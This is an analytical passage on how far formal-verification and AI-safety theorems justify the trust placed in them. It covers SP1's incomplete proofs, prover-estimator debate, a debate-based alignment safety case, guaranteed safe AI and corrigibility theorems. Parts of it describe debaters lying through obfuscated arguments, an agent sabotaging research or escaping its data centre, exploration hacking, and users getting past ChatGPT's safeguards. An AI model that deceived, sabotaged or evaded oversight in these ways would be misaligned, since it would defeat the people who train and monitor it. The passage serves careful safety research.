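Software offers a fairer test of formal verification, because researchers have looked for bugs across groups of verified programs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate several computers over a network. It found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results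 to users.

They found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered, although such errors are common even in mature unverified systems. So the proofs had largely eliminated one important kind of bug. But a crash could still have surprised a user who had heard only that the systems were verified.

A study of compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, was more favourable still. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs and checked whether different compilers translated them correctly. They reported more than 325 bugs, including some in every compiler they tested. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. CompCert had a few bugs in unverified parts, and another arose because its model of a processor left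 out a limit on the size of a number. But after about six years of processor time, the team had found no case in which CompCert's verified middle part produced wrong code, though they found errors of that kind in all the other compilers.

The seL4 operating system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware, also has a good record. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that about 8,700 lines of code met their specification. They said from the start that they had assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written low-level code were correct, and they have kept a public list of assumptions since. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a US military programme in which professional attackers received full control of one compartment of a helicopter's computer running seL4 but could not break out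 into the rest.

A listed assumption can still be false. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let programs read memory that should have been off limits. seL4's assumption about hardware was false on those processors, and its developers had to add a defence. But anyone who had read the list of assumptions would have known that the proof did not cover faulty hardware.

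### SP1 and its 62 instructions

A recent case shows that a verification claim can exceed what was proved, even when a computer checks the proofs. SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, is a zkVM (zero-knowledge virtual machine), which runs a program and produces a short certificate that it ran correctly, so others can check the result without repeating the work. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, is developing standards for such systems. SP1 follows RISC-V, a public standard for processor instructions, and checks each step against sets of equations called "chips". If the equations accepted a wrong step, someone could obtain a certificate for a false result.

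In October 2025 Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean, a programming language that checks proofs, to verify the correctness of the whole core of SP1, covering 62 instructions. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, went through the proofs for the Ethereum Foundation's zkEVM team and found complete, correct ones for 51 of the 62. The other 11 had various problems:

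| Instructions | Problem |
|---|---|
| JALR (a jump) | The theorem assumed away some valid inputs |
| SLTI (a comparison) | The theorem's assumptions contradicted each other |
| LUI, AUIPC and LD | There was no theorem |
| Six instructions that load data from memory | The proofs were unfinished, and four used the wrong specification |

SP1's jump instruction had a bug. RISC-V requires the processor to add two numbers and then clear the last binary digit, so a total of 1,001 means a jump to address 1,000. SP1 left out the second step, so it kept 1,001 and failed because it required an address divisible by four. The theorem assumed that the total was already divisible by four, which excluded the inputs that trigger the bug. According to a comment beside the assumption, it could be proved from a newer version of SP1.

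Standard RISC-V tests exposed the bug, and Succinct fixed it. The bug made SP1 unable to certify some valid programs, which an attacker might have used to disrupt a service, but it could not have led SP1 to certify a false result. The proofs had addressed only the danger of certifying false results, so Gunton thinks the announcement should have said "soundness" instead of "correctness".

SP1 implemented the comparison instruction correctly, but the theorem about it was empty because a copying mistake made one assumption require a value to be 0 and another require the same value to be 1. Lean accepted the proof despite this contradiction, a hazard Rushby had listed. After the jump bug emerged, Alex Hicks asked an AI system to list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether the assumptions were reasonable. This audit found the empty theorem and the wrong specifications, which compared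 instructions that load two or four bytes with one that loads a single byte.

Nethermind was responsible for 41 arithmetic and logic instructions, and 40 had good proofs. Succinct handled the remaining 21 itself, and 11 had good proofs. Succinct's instructions may have been harder, but a reader of the announcement would have had no reason to expect a difference.

The announcement did disclose some important limits. Each theorem covers one step of a program, and combining the steps depends on parts of SP1 that the teams had not verified, including the way it keeps track of memory. Gunton gives Succinct credit for this but considers parts of the announcement significantly misleading, partly through simplification and partly through honest mistakes. He recommends that developers:

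- say precisely which property they have proved, and for which version of the code and of the standard;
- state a few overall theorems, since readers struggle to combine dozens of small ones into a conclusion about the system;
- recheck the proofs whenever the relevant code changes; and
- test the claims, and have both a fresh reviewer and an AI system examine the work, before announcing anything.

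### Comparing the cases

| Case | What was proved | What people claimed or believed | Where the problem lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | One link between two abstract descriptions | The chip conforms to its specification | Missing links in the chain |
| OAEP | Security against a weaker attacker | Security against a stronger one | An error in the reasoning |
| Bluetooth pairing | Security of a simplified protocol | Security of the real one | A detail the model left out |
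| Wi-Fi handshake | The key stays secret | Traffic is safe | Key installation, which the model left out |
| Distributed systems | The core protocols are correct | The systems are verified | Mostly unverified connecting code |
| CompCert | Most translation steps preserve meaning | Much the same | A few bugs outside the verified part |
| seL4 | The code meets its specification, given listed assumptions | Much the same | A hardware assumption, on some processors |
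| SP1 | 51 instructions, one step at a time | 62 instructions and the entire core | Missing, unfinished or misdirected theorems |

OAEP is the only case where the main problem was in the steps of a published proof. We can't use the table to estimate how often proofs mislead people, since most of these cases are well known because something went wrong.

CompCert and seL4 earned more trust than the others mainly because their developers claimed roughly what they had proved. Outside testing also supported their claims, using millions of random programs for CompCert and professional attackers for seL4.

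## What does the alignment argument based on AI debate rest on?

The most detailed attempt to build an AI safety case around an alignment theorem relies on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides which is right. Researchers at AISI published a sketch of the safety case in May 2025. The theorem they had in mind appeared a month later and contained an error, which a larger team corrected in July 2026.

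### Training by debate

Developers commonly train an AI system by having people rate its answers. This works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. A system more capable than its raters could earn high ratings for answers that merely look right. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed helping the rater with a second AI system of similar ability that looks for faults in the first system's answers.

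*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. A second AI reviews the change and claims that one function returns the wrong value. The coder defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The reviewer disputes a single step, which calls a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge now has to check only the version number, and whichever AI is right about it wins the reward.

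The debate follows one line of argument, but each side has to be ready for any line its opponent might choose. The 2018 paper included a proof that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time could settle questions far too hard for the judge to work out alone. The proof allowed the debaters unlimited computing power, which real AI systems don't have.

In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could exploit an opponent's limits. She had run into the problem, now known as the obfuscated arguments problem, in experiments with human debaters. In one example, the debate is about a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but there is no known efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater, Alice, claims that it is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Her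 opponent, Bob, knows that at least one claim is false, but not which. He has to pick one to challenge, and Alice then divides that range in the same way.

If Alice makes ten claims at each level, only one of which is false, and the debate goes three levels deep, Bob finds the flaw one time in 1,000. Alice wins the other 999 debates, although both of them know she is wrong, so training on these results would reward her for lying.

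An earlier solution, from 2024, required debaters to write out their whole argument in a form a person could check. This protects an honest debater with limited computing power, but it loses the main advantage of debate, which is that nobody has to produce or read the whole argument.

### How prover-estimator debate works

The newer protocol changes what Bob has to do. He no longer looks for the flaw, and instead estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. A debate runs as follows:

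1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims that are meant to support it.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on the answers to the ones before it.
4. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat the process.
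6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly.

Alice earns a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's estimate. After that, each round checks whether Bob's new probabilities fit his previous one. If his previous probability was p, Alice's reward is proportional to

a × (outcome − p)

where a is +1 if she said p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. In the last round, the outcome is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 otherwise. In earlier rounds, it comes from Bob's own probabilities for the subclaims. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's.

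Suppose again that Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob can say that each is 90 per cent likely to be true. If Alice picks one and says 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Saying it is too high also gains her nothing on average. She would profit only if she could tell which claim was false, and her trick works only when Bob can't tell either.

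Suppose Alice's claim is true and Bob says it is only 20 per cent likely. To be consistent, he has to give a low probability to some of the subclaims that support it, and Alice picks the worst of these. Bob can keep giving low estimates until the human judge looks at a true claim that he called unlikely. Or he can switch to honest estimates partway down, but they will be inconsistent with his earlier ones. Either way Alice wins that round, and the rewards increase so steeply each round that this win outweighs any earlier losses.

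### What the theorem guarantees

The first version of the paper turned this reasoning into two results. Here n is the length of the question in bits and ε is a tolerance for errors in Bob's probabilities.

- Completeness: if Alice is honest and has a suitable way of breaking the question down, her average reward is at least (1 − ε)/n, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for every strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most P(Alice is correct)/n + η. Bob can make the margin η smaller by using more computing power.

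A breakdown is suitable if Alice knows the correct answer to every subclaim and the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. If nearly all questions have suitable breakdowns, the two results together imply that Alice answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 4ε in any Stackelberg equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy, Bob responds as well as he can, and Alice could not do noticeably better by committing to a different strategy.

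The theorem is a real achievement, but it falls far short of establishing anything about a trained system. With ε at 0.1, it guarantees only that Alice is right more than 60 per cent of the time. A guarantee of 99 per cent needs ε to be 0.0025. These percentages are averages over questions, not worst-case guarantees.

The incentive to be honest may be very weak. A 1,000-character question takes about 8,000 bits to store, so an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only about 1/8,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this an improvement, since the incentive could be far weaker under the older rules.

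They also describe Bob's computing effort as comparable to Alice's. This is true in the complexity-theory sense, which concerns how effort grows as questions get longer. The formula in the first version contains a factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For ε = 0.1 and a full argument of length n², q is about 12,800 if we take the unstated constants to be 1. The factor then has more than 7,000 digits. The formula gives an upper limit, so a real Bob might need vastly less effort, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that he would.

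The proof establishes that a good enough Bob exists, but it doesn't provide a way to train him. It constructs him by a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody could carry it out on the questions people would want to use debate for.

The argument also assumes that the two debaters, Alice and Bob, have the same abilities. The mathematics includes this condition, as a set of functions that both can use, but the paper didn't state it in words. Irving acknowledged the omission in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a blog post explaining the protocol, after a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. If Alice were a stronger model than Bob, or a very different one, she might be able to defend arguments whose flaws he couldn't find.

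### Stable and unstable arguments

In the first version, stability had the following definition. Let qᵢ be Bob's probability that subclaim i is true, given the answers to the subclaims before it, and let pᵢ be the correct value, which is 0 or 1. The argument is stable if, whenever

|qᵢ − pᵢ| < ε for every subclaim and every possible set of earlier answers,

it follows that

|P(main claim, using Bob's values) − P(main claim, using the correct values)| < ρε

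The theorem sets ρ to one half, so if ε is 0.1, errors of up to 10 percentage points in the subclaims may shift the main claim by no more than 5 points.

Suppose Alice argues that a drug works because at least two out of three good studies found that it does. All three did, but Bob gives each only a 90 per cent chance of being right. The chance that at least two of the three are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent. This is under 5 per cent, so the argument is stable.

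Suppose instead she argues that a program is correct because each of its three steps is. If Bob gives each step a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all three are correct is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. The main claim has shifted by 27 points, so the argument is unstable. Even with two steps, the shift would be 19 points.

Barnes pointed out in the comments on the blog post that any argument that needs every step to be right has this problem. Ordinary mathematical proofs are like this, and so is the most natural way to break down a long computation, which is to claim that both halves are correct. If Alice has only an argument of this kind, she loses even when she is right, because the protocol can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this in order to reject false arguments. They say that debate needs stability to be useful but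 not to be safe.

### The error and its correction

According to a footnote in the corrected version, the way an earlier preprint defined stability caused an error in its main theorem. The original definition used conditional probabilities, and the new one uses marginal probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who did not write the first version, found and fixed the error.

A conditional probability here is the chance that a subclaim is true given particular answers to the earlier ones. A marginal probability is its overall chance, averaged over the possible answers. The difference matters when errors occur together. Suppose two studies are both right, and Bob says that the first has a 90 per cent chance of being right and that the second is right exactly when the first is. His marginal probability for the second study is also 90 per cent, which is 10 points off. But his conditional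 probability for it, if the first study is wrong, is zero, which is 100 points off. The old definition only required an argument to withstand errors within a limit on conditional probabilities, so it did not cover errors like Bob's.

For the three drug studies, the old definition allows only nearly independent errors, which keeps the chance that two or more studies are wrong below 2.8 per cent. If each study has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong overall, but the errors can coincide in any pattern, the chance that two or more are wrong can be as high as 15 per cent. An argument that looked stable may therefore be much less stable. The numerical results above come from the first version and may not carry over.

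The error affected the result that an honest Alice earns more. Without that result, neither honesty nor lying would have a guaranteed advantage, and the conclusion about equilibrium would not follow. The error did not undermine the result that a lying Alice earns close to nothing, because the soundness proof in the first version did not use stability.

The correction came about 13 months after the blog post, sooner than for any of the ten flawed cryptographic proofs that Koblitz and Menezes listed. As with OAEP, the repair changed an assumption, so anyone with evidence for the old version of stability would need to check whether that evidence supported the new one.

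### Evidence with a shared blind spot

The first version also offered a way to make unstable arguments stable. Wherever an argument depended on a human judgement, Alice would supply several independent pieces of evidence for the same point, and the majority would decide. John von Neumann used the same idea in the 1950s to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts.

Taking the majority across several pieces of evidence works very well if the pieces are independent. If the judge gets each piece wrong 10 per cent of the time, a majority of five is wrong 0.9 per cent of the time, and a majority of 21 is wrong slightly more than once in a million times.

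Now suppose that on 5 per cent of questions the judge has a blind spot, such as a mistaken belief about statistics, and misjudges every piece of evidence. On the other questions its errors are independent, and just rare enough that it still misjudges each piece 10 per cent of the time across all questions. A majority of five is now wrong 5.1 per cent of the time. With 21 pieces the figure is still about 5 per cent, and more evidence cannot bring it below 5 per cent.

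| Pieces of evidence | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

Measuring the judge's accuracy on one piece of evidence at a time would give 10 per cent in both situations. Checking whether errors cluster on the same questions could reveal the blind spot, but only where the right answers are already known. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that asking the judge more questions cannot verify independence. Verifying it requires other knowledge, such as where the evidence came from. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by someone outside the field, tries to work the problem out formally, though its author says no specialist has checked it.

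This assumption also qualifies the claim that stability doesn't matter for safety. If the protocol rejects unstable arguments, instability only means losing some useful answers. But if developers use majority votes to turn an unstable argument into a stable one, safety requires independence, because when the errors in the evidence are correlated, the new argument can support a wrong conclusion with high confidence. The first version of the paper makes this point in its discussion section, although its introduction says that stability is required only for usefulness.

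The corrected version leaves out the majority-vote construction. It is still unknown how often the questions people care about have stable arguments.

### The safety case sketch

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman AI agent for its own research. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, on tasks that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

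The company trains the agent by debate to be honest, which in the sketch means giving correct answers. Its safety case makes four key claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game, an approximate global equilibrium.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, because training continues.
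4. An agent with an error rate of at most ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

(These error rates are separate from the tolerance ε in the theorem.)

Buhl and colleagues call this type of argument, which holds that high performance in training implies approximate alignment, an asymptotic guarantee. The name could mislead because a guarantee ordinarily means something already secured, while this conclusion depends on all the claims that support it. Another name, an "incentives" argument, seems less likely to be misunderstood.

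The fourth claim restricts the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. More precisely, the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next round of training, must be small compared with everything at stake. Buhl and colleagues think this probably won't be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope developers could use early systems in low-stakes settings to do the research needed to make later ones safe.

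The sketch compares the number of errors the agent is likely to make in one run with the number it would need for sabotage. Say a run involves 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1 per cent and successful sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If errors occur at random, the chance of 30 or more in one run is about one in five million. But the average would be the same if a third of the runs had 30 bad actions each and the rest had none. Buhl and colleagues sensibly assume that every error does as much harm as it could, but a developer would also need evidence about how errors are spread across runs, which an average error rate doesn't provide.

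The second claim involves a hypothetical process called M, an exhaustive version of debate in which the debaters explore every possible subclaim and a simulated human judge rules on every branch. The sketch compares debate with M because nobody can check the agent's answers directly. The developer must argue that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true. The theorem would help only with the first argument.

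The sketch is open about what supports each part of the argument:

| Key claim | What it requires | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models that play the equilibrium efficiently exist | A future proof |
| 1 | Training has converged | Signs of diminishing returns |
| 1 | Training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time | A result about much simpler games, which they call weak evidence |
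| 1 | Exploration hacking is the main thing that could go wrong | "Mostly a hunch", with an empty evidence box |
| 1 | The models are not exploration hacking | No known method |
| 2 | Debate closely matches M | A future proof |
| 2 | M's way of arguing leads to the truth | Theoretical arguments, with known objections |
| 2 | Human judges are accurate enough | Future experiments, such as trial debates |
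| 2 | The simulated judge copies human judges faithfully | Future tests of whether it is capable of deception |
| 2 | Small errors do not change M's answers (stability) | An empty evidence box |
| 3 | Continued training keeps errors down | Checks that the developer has set it up properly |
| 4 | Sabotage takes many bad actions | Analysis of possible attacks |
| 4 | The agent won't make that many in one run | A calculation |

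Exploration hacking is when a model deliberately avoids trying certain strategies in training, so that training never reinforces them. A debater might hold back a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Training could then settle at a point that only looks like the equilibrium. The safety case therefore needs what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up high rewards from strategies they haven't tried. One idea is to freeze Alice, train Bob further against her, and see whether her reward falls. Buhl and colleagues are hopeful about this research, but they don't yet know how to obtain such guarantees and consider this a major gap.

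Proofs would settle only two of the 13 items, and this kind of theorem would probably not help with most of the others. Buhl and colleagues write that they "do not think it is currently possible to make a strong alignment argument".

The sketch also works through only one of the three threats it identifies, leaving out malicious code and the agent's escape from the data centre. It still describes the debate protocol as forthcoming and mentions neither the error in the theorem nor the correction. The error doesn't contradict the sketch, which presents the proof as something still needed. Feakins and colleagues' complaint about safety cases written only for release applies only partly, since training and monitoring continue during deployment.

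### Does debate training work in practice?

The theorem is about equilibria, so the first key claim depends heavily on whether training gets close to one. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train language models with the whole prover-estimator protocol. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages several thousand words long. Alice and Bob both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with about a billion parameters. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge.

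Training ran for up to 100 rounds. Bob learned in every round to match his probabilities to the judge's verdicts, and Alice learned in every fifth round to earn more reward. Guan and Hou found that debate consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models settled into strategies that exploited Bob's weaknesses, or into exchanges that conveyed no useful information. They conclude that ordinary training won't necessarily find an equilibrium that rewards honesty, even when one exists.

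This conclusion may well be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. A model with a billion parameters is tiny by 2026 standards, and in runs without training, Bob sometimes failed to state a valid probability. Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but this is hard to tell from models that struggle with the rules.

The training also differed from the theory. Bob is supposed to respond as well as possible to a fixed Alice, but he had only five rounds of learning between changes to Alice, which may be far too few. He was also learning to match the judge's verdicts on subclaims, rather than to minimise Alice's reward as in the theory. To reflect stability, Guan and Hou had the judge check each final claim several times and took a majority vote. Repeated checks by similar language models could easily share a blind spot, and even checks that didn't would not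 make an unstable argument stable. The experiment didn't meet the theorem's assumptions, so it doesn't test the theorem. It does show that a fairly natural attempt to apply the theorem can fail, which a developer relying on the proof alone would have had no reason to expect.

There have been stronger tests of debate in general. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters could see information that the judge couldn't, but not when the debaters and the judge had much the same information. *When does debate help a weak judge?* used harder problems from programming, logic puzzles and olympiad mathematics. A judge who heard one AI argue its case at length accepted false answers much more often than a judge who heard a debate. However, a judge who heard only a single opening statement also avoided most of these mistakes, so long one-sided persuasion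 may be what causes them.

*Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitated training by generating several arguments and keeping the best. Choosing among ten arguments raised accuracy by 20 to 40 per cent, but in some cases the winning arguments exploited the judge's weaknesses. Neither study appears to test whether training reaches the equilibrium the theorem describes.

Barnes would like to see experiments that use well-informed, well-trained human judges and require debate to produce the right answer very reliably, not just beat a baseline. Irving agreed and said that most experiments since the original ones had been too weak to detect the obfuscated arguments problem.

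### Has the theorem received too much credit?

When the blog post appeared, Barnes praised the technical work on the protocol but thought the paper's title, which refers to "avoiding obfuscation", was "a bit misleading". She thought the result should not substantially change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods like debate. Irving replied that he agreed.

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, was less sure. He suggested that many people had feared obfuscation would let liars win, and that a proof that it need only prevent some honest arguments from winning should reassure them. Barnes answered that she had always understood the problem this way. Anyone can defeat obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be one. The hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look similar, and she did not think the protocol did this for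 the examples in her original post.

The soundness result gives some reason to doubt that lying would always be advantageous under debate. It is much less informative about whether debate would work on hard research questions, since those questions may not have stable arguments.

Barnes believed that the title would change in the next version. The July 2026 version keeps it, though the abstract says only that the protocol "mitigates" the problem under certain stability assumptions. Many people who cite a paper will remember little beyond its title. The wording also goes further than the mathematics in a few other places. The discussion in the first version says the results show, intuitively, that debate rules can make training lead to correct behaviour in most cases, but the theorem is about equilibria and leaves open whether training reaches them. Buhl and colleagues suggest that, given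 a theorem bounding the error rate, one should "put significant weight on full intent alignment", meaning that the system really is trying to do what people want. A low error rate is some evidence of that, but a system with other aims could also have one. Buhl and colleagues add that they are far from confident in these ideas.

Guan and Hou describe the soundness result as making a dishonest Alice's expected reward negative, but the theorem only keeps it close to zero. They also treat stability and independent evidence as the same condition, although independent evidence was just one way to achieve stability.

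Overall, this looks more like good practice than unearned credibility. The people with the most to gain from the theorem published a safety case with empty evidence boxes and said that it was not yet strong. When others found an error in the proof, the researchers corrected it, explained it early in the paper and made the people who found it co-authors. There is no sign that any developer has cited the theorem to justify deploying a system, or that any regulator has accepted it. The risk is that later users could copy the structure of the sketch, put the corrected proof in the two places that call for one, and give less attention to the boxes that are still empty.

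## What has been claimed about AI on the strength of theorems?

The researchers who proved the debate theorem claimed fairly little for it. Other theorems about AI have been described in stronger terms, such as "guaranteed", "provably" and "impossible". Some of these terms overstate what was proved, though there is much less evidence that anyone has acted on them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the most prominent proposal for proving AI safe. Its 17 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, argue that tests can't provide enough confidence in dangerous systems. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They would like better theory to make AI safer, as it did for bridges. About a quarter of the bridges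 built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

Their guarantee would come from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model.

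Suppose an AI runs a water treatment plant. The specification might require chlorine to stay within set limits. The world model would describe how dosing, flow and temperature affect chlorine, and the verifier would check each change the AI proposed before it took effect. If the model left out a corroded valve, the verifier could approve a change that poisoned the water, even if its proof contained no errors.

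Dalrymple and colleagues use "guarantee" to mean a proof that the system always meets the specification, an upper bound on the chance that it won't, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes accurate as computing power grows. Readers may therefore assume there is a proof when there is only an estimate.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. At level 0 there is no model, and the developer's assumptions stay hidden in the training data. Level 1 is a simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and at level 5 the specification has to hold in every possible world. One system could mix levels, with a strong model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. A similar scale for specifications goes up to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context.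 The scales are useful because two systems that both have a "guarantee" could be several levels apart.

### Can anyone build the world model?

The main objection is that nobody has a world model good enough to cover the most important risks. Critics such as Andrew Dickson argue that proofs apply to systems of symbols and rules, whereas the worst effects of AI would involve human bodies, minds and societies. An engineer can prove that a drone's software follows its design without proving that the drone will never hurt anyone.

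Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection, and one of their replies is that a model can allow for its own errors. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step of the AI's work, a proof that covers n steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system meets the specification. This is a fair way to state the guarantee, but the model would have to be very accurate. Over 1,000 steps, an error chance of one in 1,000 per step gives a probability of at least about 37 per cent, and one in 10,000 gives about 90 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent would require an error chance of about one in 100,000.

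They also argue that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such an AI is possible, accurate models must be possible too. This seems only partly right. A burglar needs to know one way into a building, while a guard needs to know them all. Likewise, an AI might understand the world well enough to cause harm before anyone had a model that covered every way it could do so.

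The most persuasive reply from proponents of world models is that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. People can then examine the assumptions, though some may still be false.

Ammann (2025), a co-author of the paper, later defended it at more length in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, which argues that a world model has to be accurate but not exact. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, a proof can rely on it without anyone knowing the actual temperature. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that could happen and some things that couldn't.

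A model that allows for too much can make every proof fail. A delivery robot might be provably safe if the model assumes that pedestrians never move faster than a sprinter. If the model also allows pedestrians to throw themselves under the wheels at any moment, the robot is provably safe only if it stays parked. In the comments on Ammann's post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had given a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, called it "risible" to claim that anyone could find overapproximations that were both sound and informative. Another commenter asked what an overapproximation of human psychology would look like, since a capable AI might exploit that psychology.

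Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, replied that some critics had misread the proposal. One much-discussed example was a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make dangerous sequences. Dickson had pointed out how hard it would be to predict what an arbitrary sequence does to a human body. Omohundro said that nobody had proposed doing so. Instead, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a "gatekeeper" would stop an AI from making any others. This is much more practical, and it resembles the small verified program that blocks any command outside a fixed list. But the theorem would then be about the gatekeeper, and the claim that the permitted sequences are harmless would depend on the board.

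Omohundro also expected AI to make theorem proving and verified software widely available. AI systems have since become very good at proving theorems, which helps with the verifier but much less with checking whether the world model is right.

Some of the dispute is about the word "guarantee". Ammann suggests monitoring the AI in use and switching to a trusted backup if events contradict the world model. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless to anyone who believed they had a guarantee. He would be right if the guarantee were unconditional, but one that depends on a world model gives people good reason to keep checking the model.

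Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but current or near-future AI in general when arguing that it matters. He allowed that these were often different advocates. Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, and says it is not a solution to all AI risk. One researcher who works on the approach commented that its name is "a misnomer" if it is just one imperfect layer of protection among several.

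### "100% guarantee given specified assumptions"

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses similar language and has much wider backing. It sets out research priorities for AI safety and followed a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A short passage on verification says that formal verification "provides a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions".

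This is correct, but it is true of every valid theorem, including the toy theorem about honesty.

Song and colleagues say in the document's next paragraph that these techniques can't yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, though further research may change that. They also distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification meets people's needs. The whole passage gives a realistic view, but a policy brief that quoted only the words "100% guarantee" would mislead its readers. There is no sign that anyone has written such a brief.

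### A provably corrigible agent

Nayebi makes bolder claims in his abstract, where he presents "the first implementable framework for corrigibility, with provable guarantees" for agents that act over many rounds. He writes that the chance of a safety violation stays bounded "while still ensuring net human benefit", even when the agent has learned its goals imperfectly. According to the abstract, only ordinary machine-learning work on data and generalisation remains.

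The theorem doesn't support the claim about benefit over many rounds. Suppose that what happens in each round is worth between −B and B to the human. Let g be the lowest expected value in any round while the agent keeps to its safety goals. The theorem gives a lower limit on how much better off the human is than if the agent had been switched off at the start. This limit has the form

(g − B) × (a positive number) − (a penalty for errors)

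Since g can't be more than B, the first part is never above zero, and the penalty only lowers the total. Nayebi describes the result as informative when g is at least B, which requires every round to be worth the maximum, and even then the theorem allows no error. If an agent with perfect learning reliably achieves 0.9 out of a possible 1, and the discount factor is 0.05, the theorem guarantees only that the human will be no more than about 0.11 worse off than with the agent switched off. Such an agent may well do a lot of good, but the theorem doesn't establish that. Nayebi's separate theorem for a single round does allow some error.

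The theorem also covers only agents that discount the future heavily, since it requires a discount factor below 1/9. Nayebi suggests that developers could adjust the weights on the agent's goals as the discount factor rises, but the 1/9 limit applies whatever the weights are.

Nayebi's own abstract therefore left out some of the claim's conditions, and *The Oversight Game* later cited the claim without the rest. An engineer who started from the abstract might conclude that only the data collection remained.

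### A cautious guardrail

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes its result much more carefully. The aim is a guardrail that blocks any AI action that is too likely to cause harm. The true chance of harm depends on how the world works, which is uncertain, so the guardrail has a list of theories about the world and updates the probability of each as data comes in.

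Suppose an AI proposes to mix two chemicals, and the guardrail is considering three theories:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1% | 0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 10% | 0.025 |
| C | 0.05 | 90% | 0.045 |

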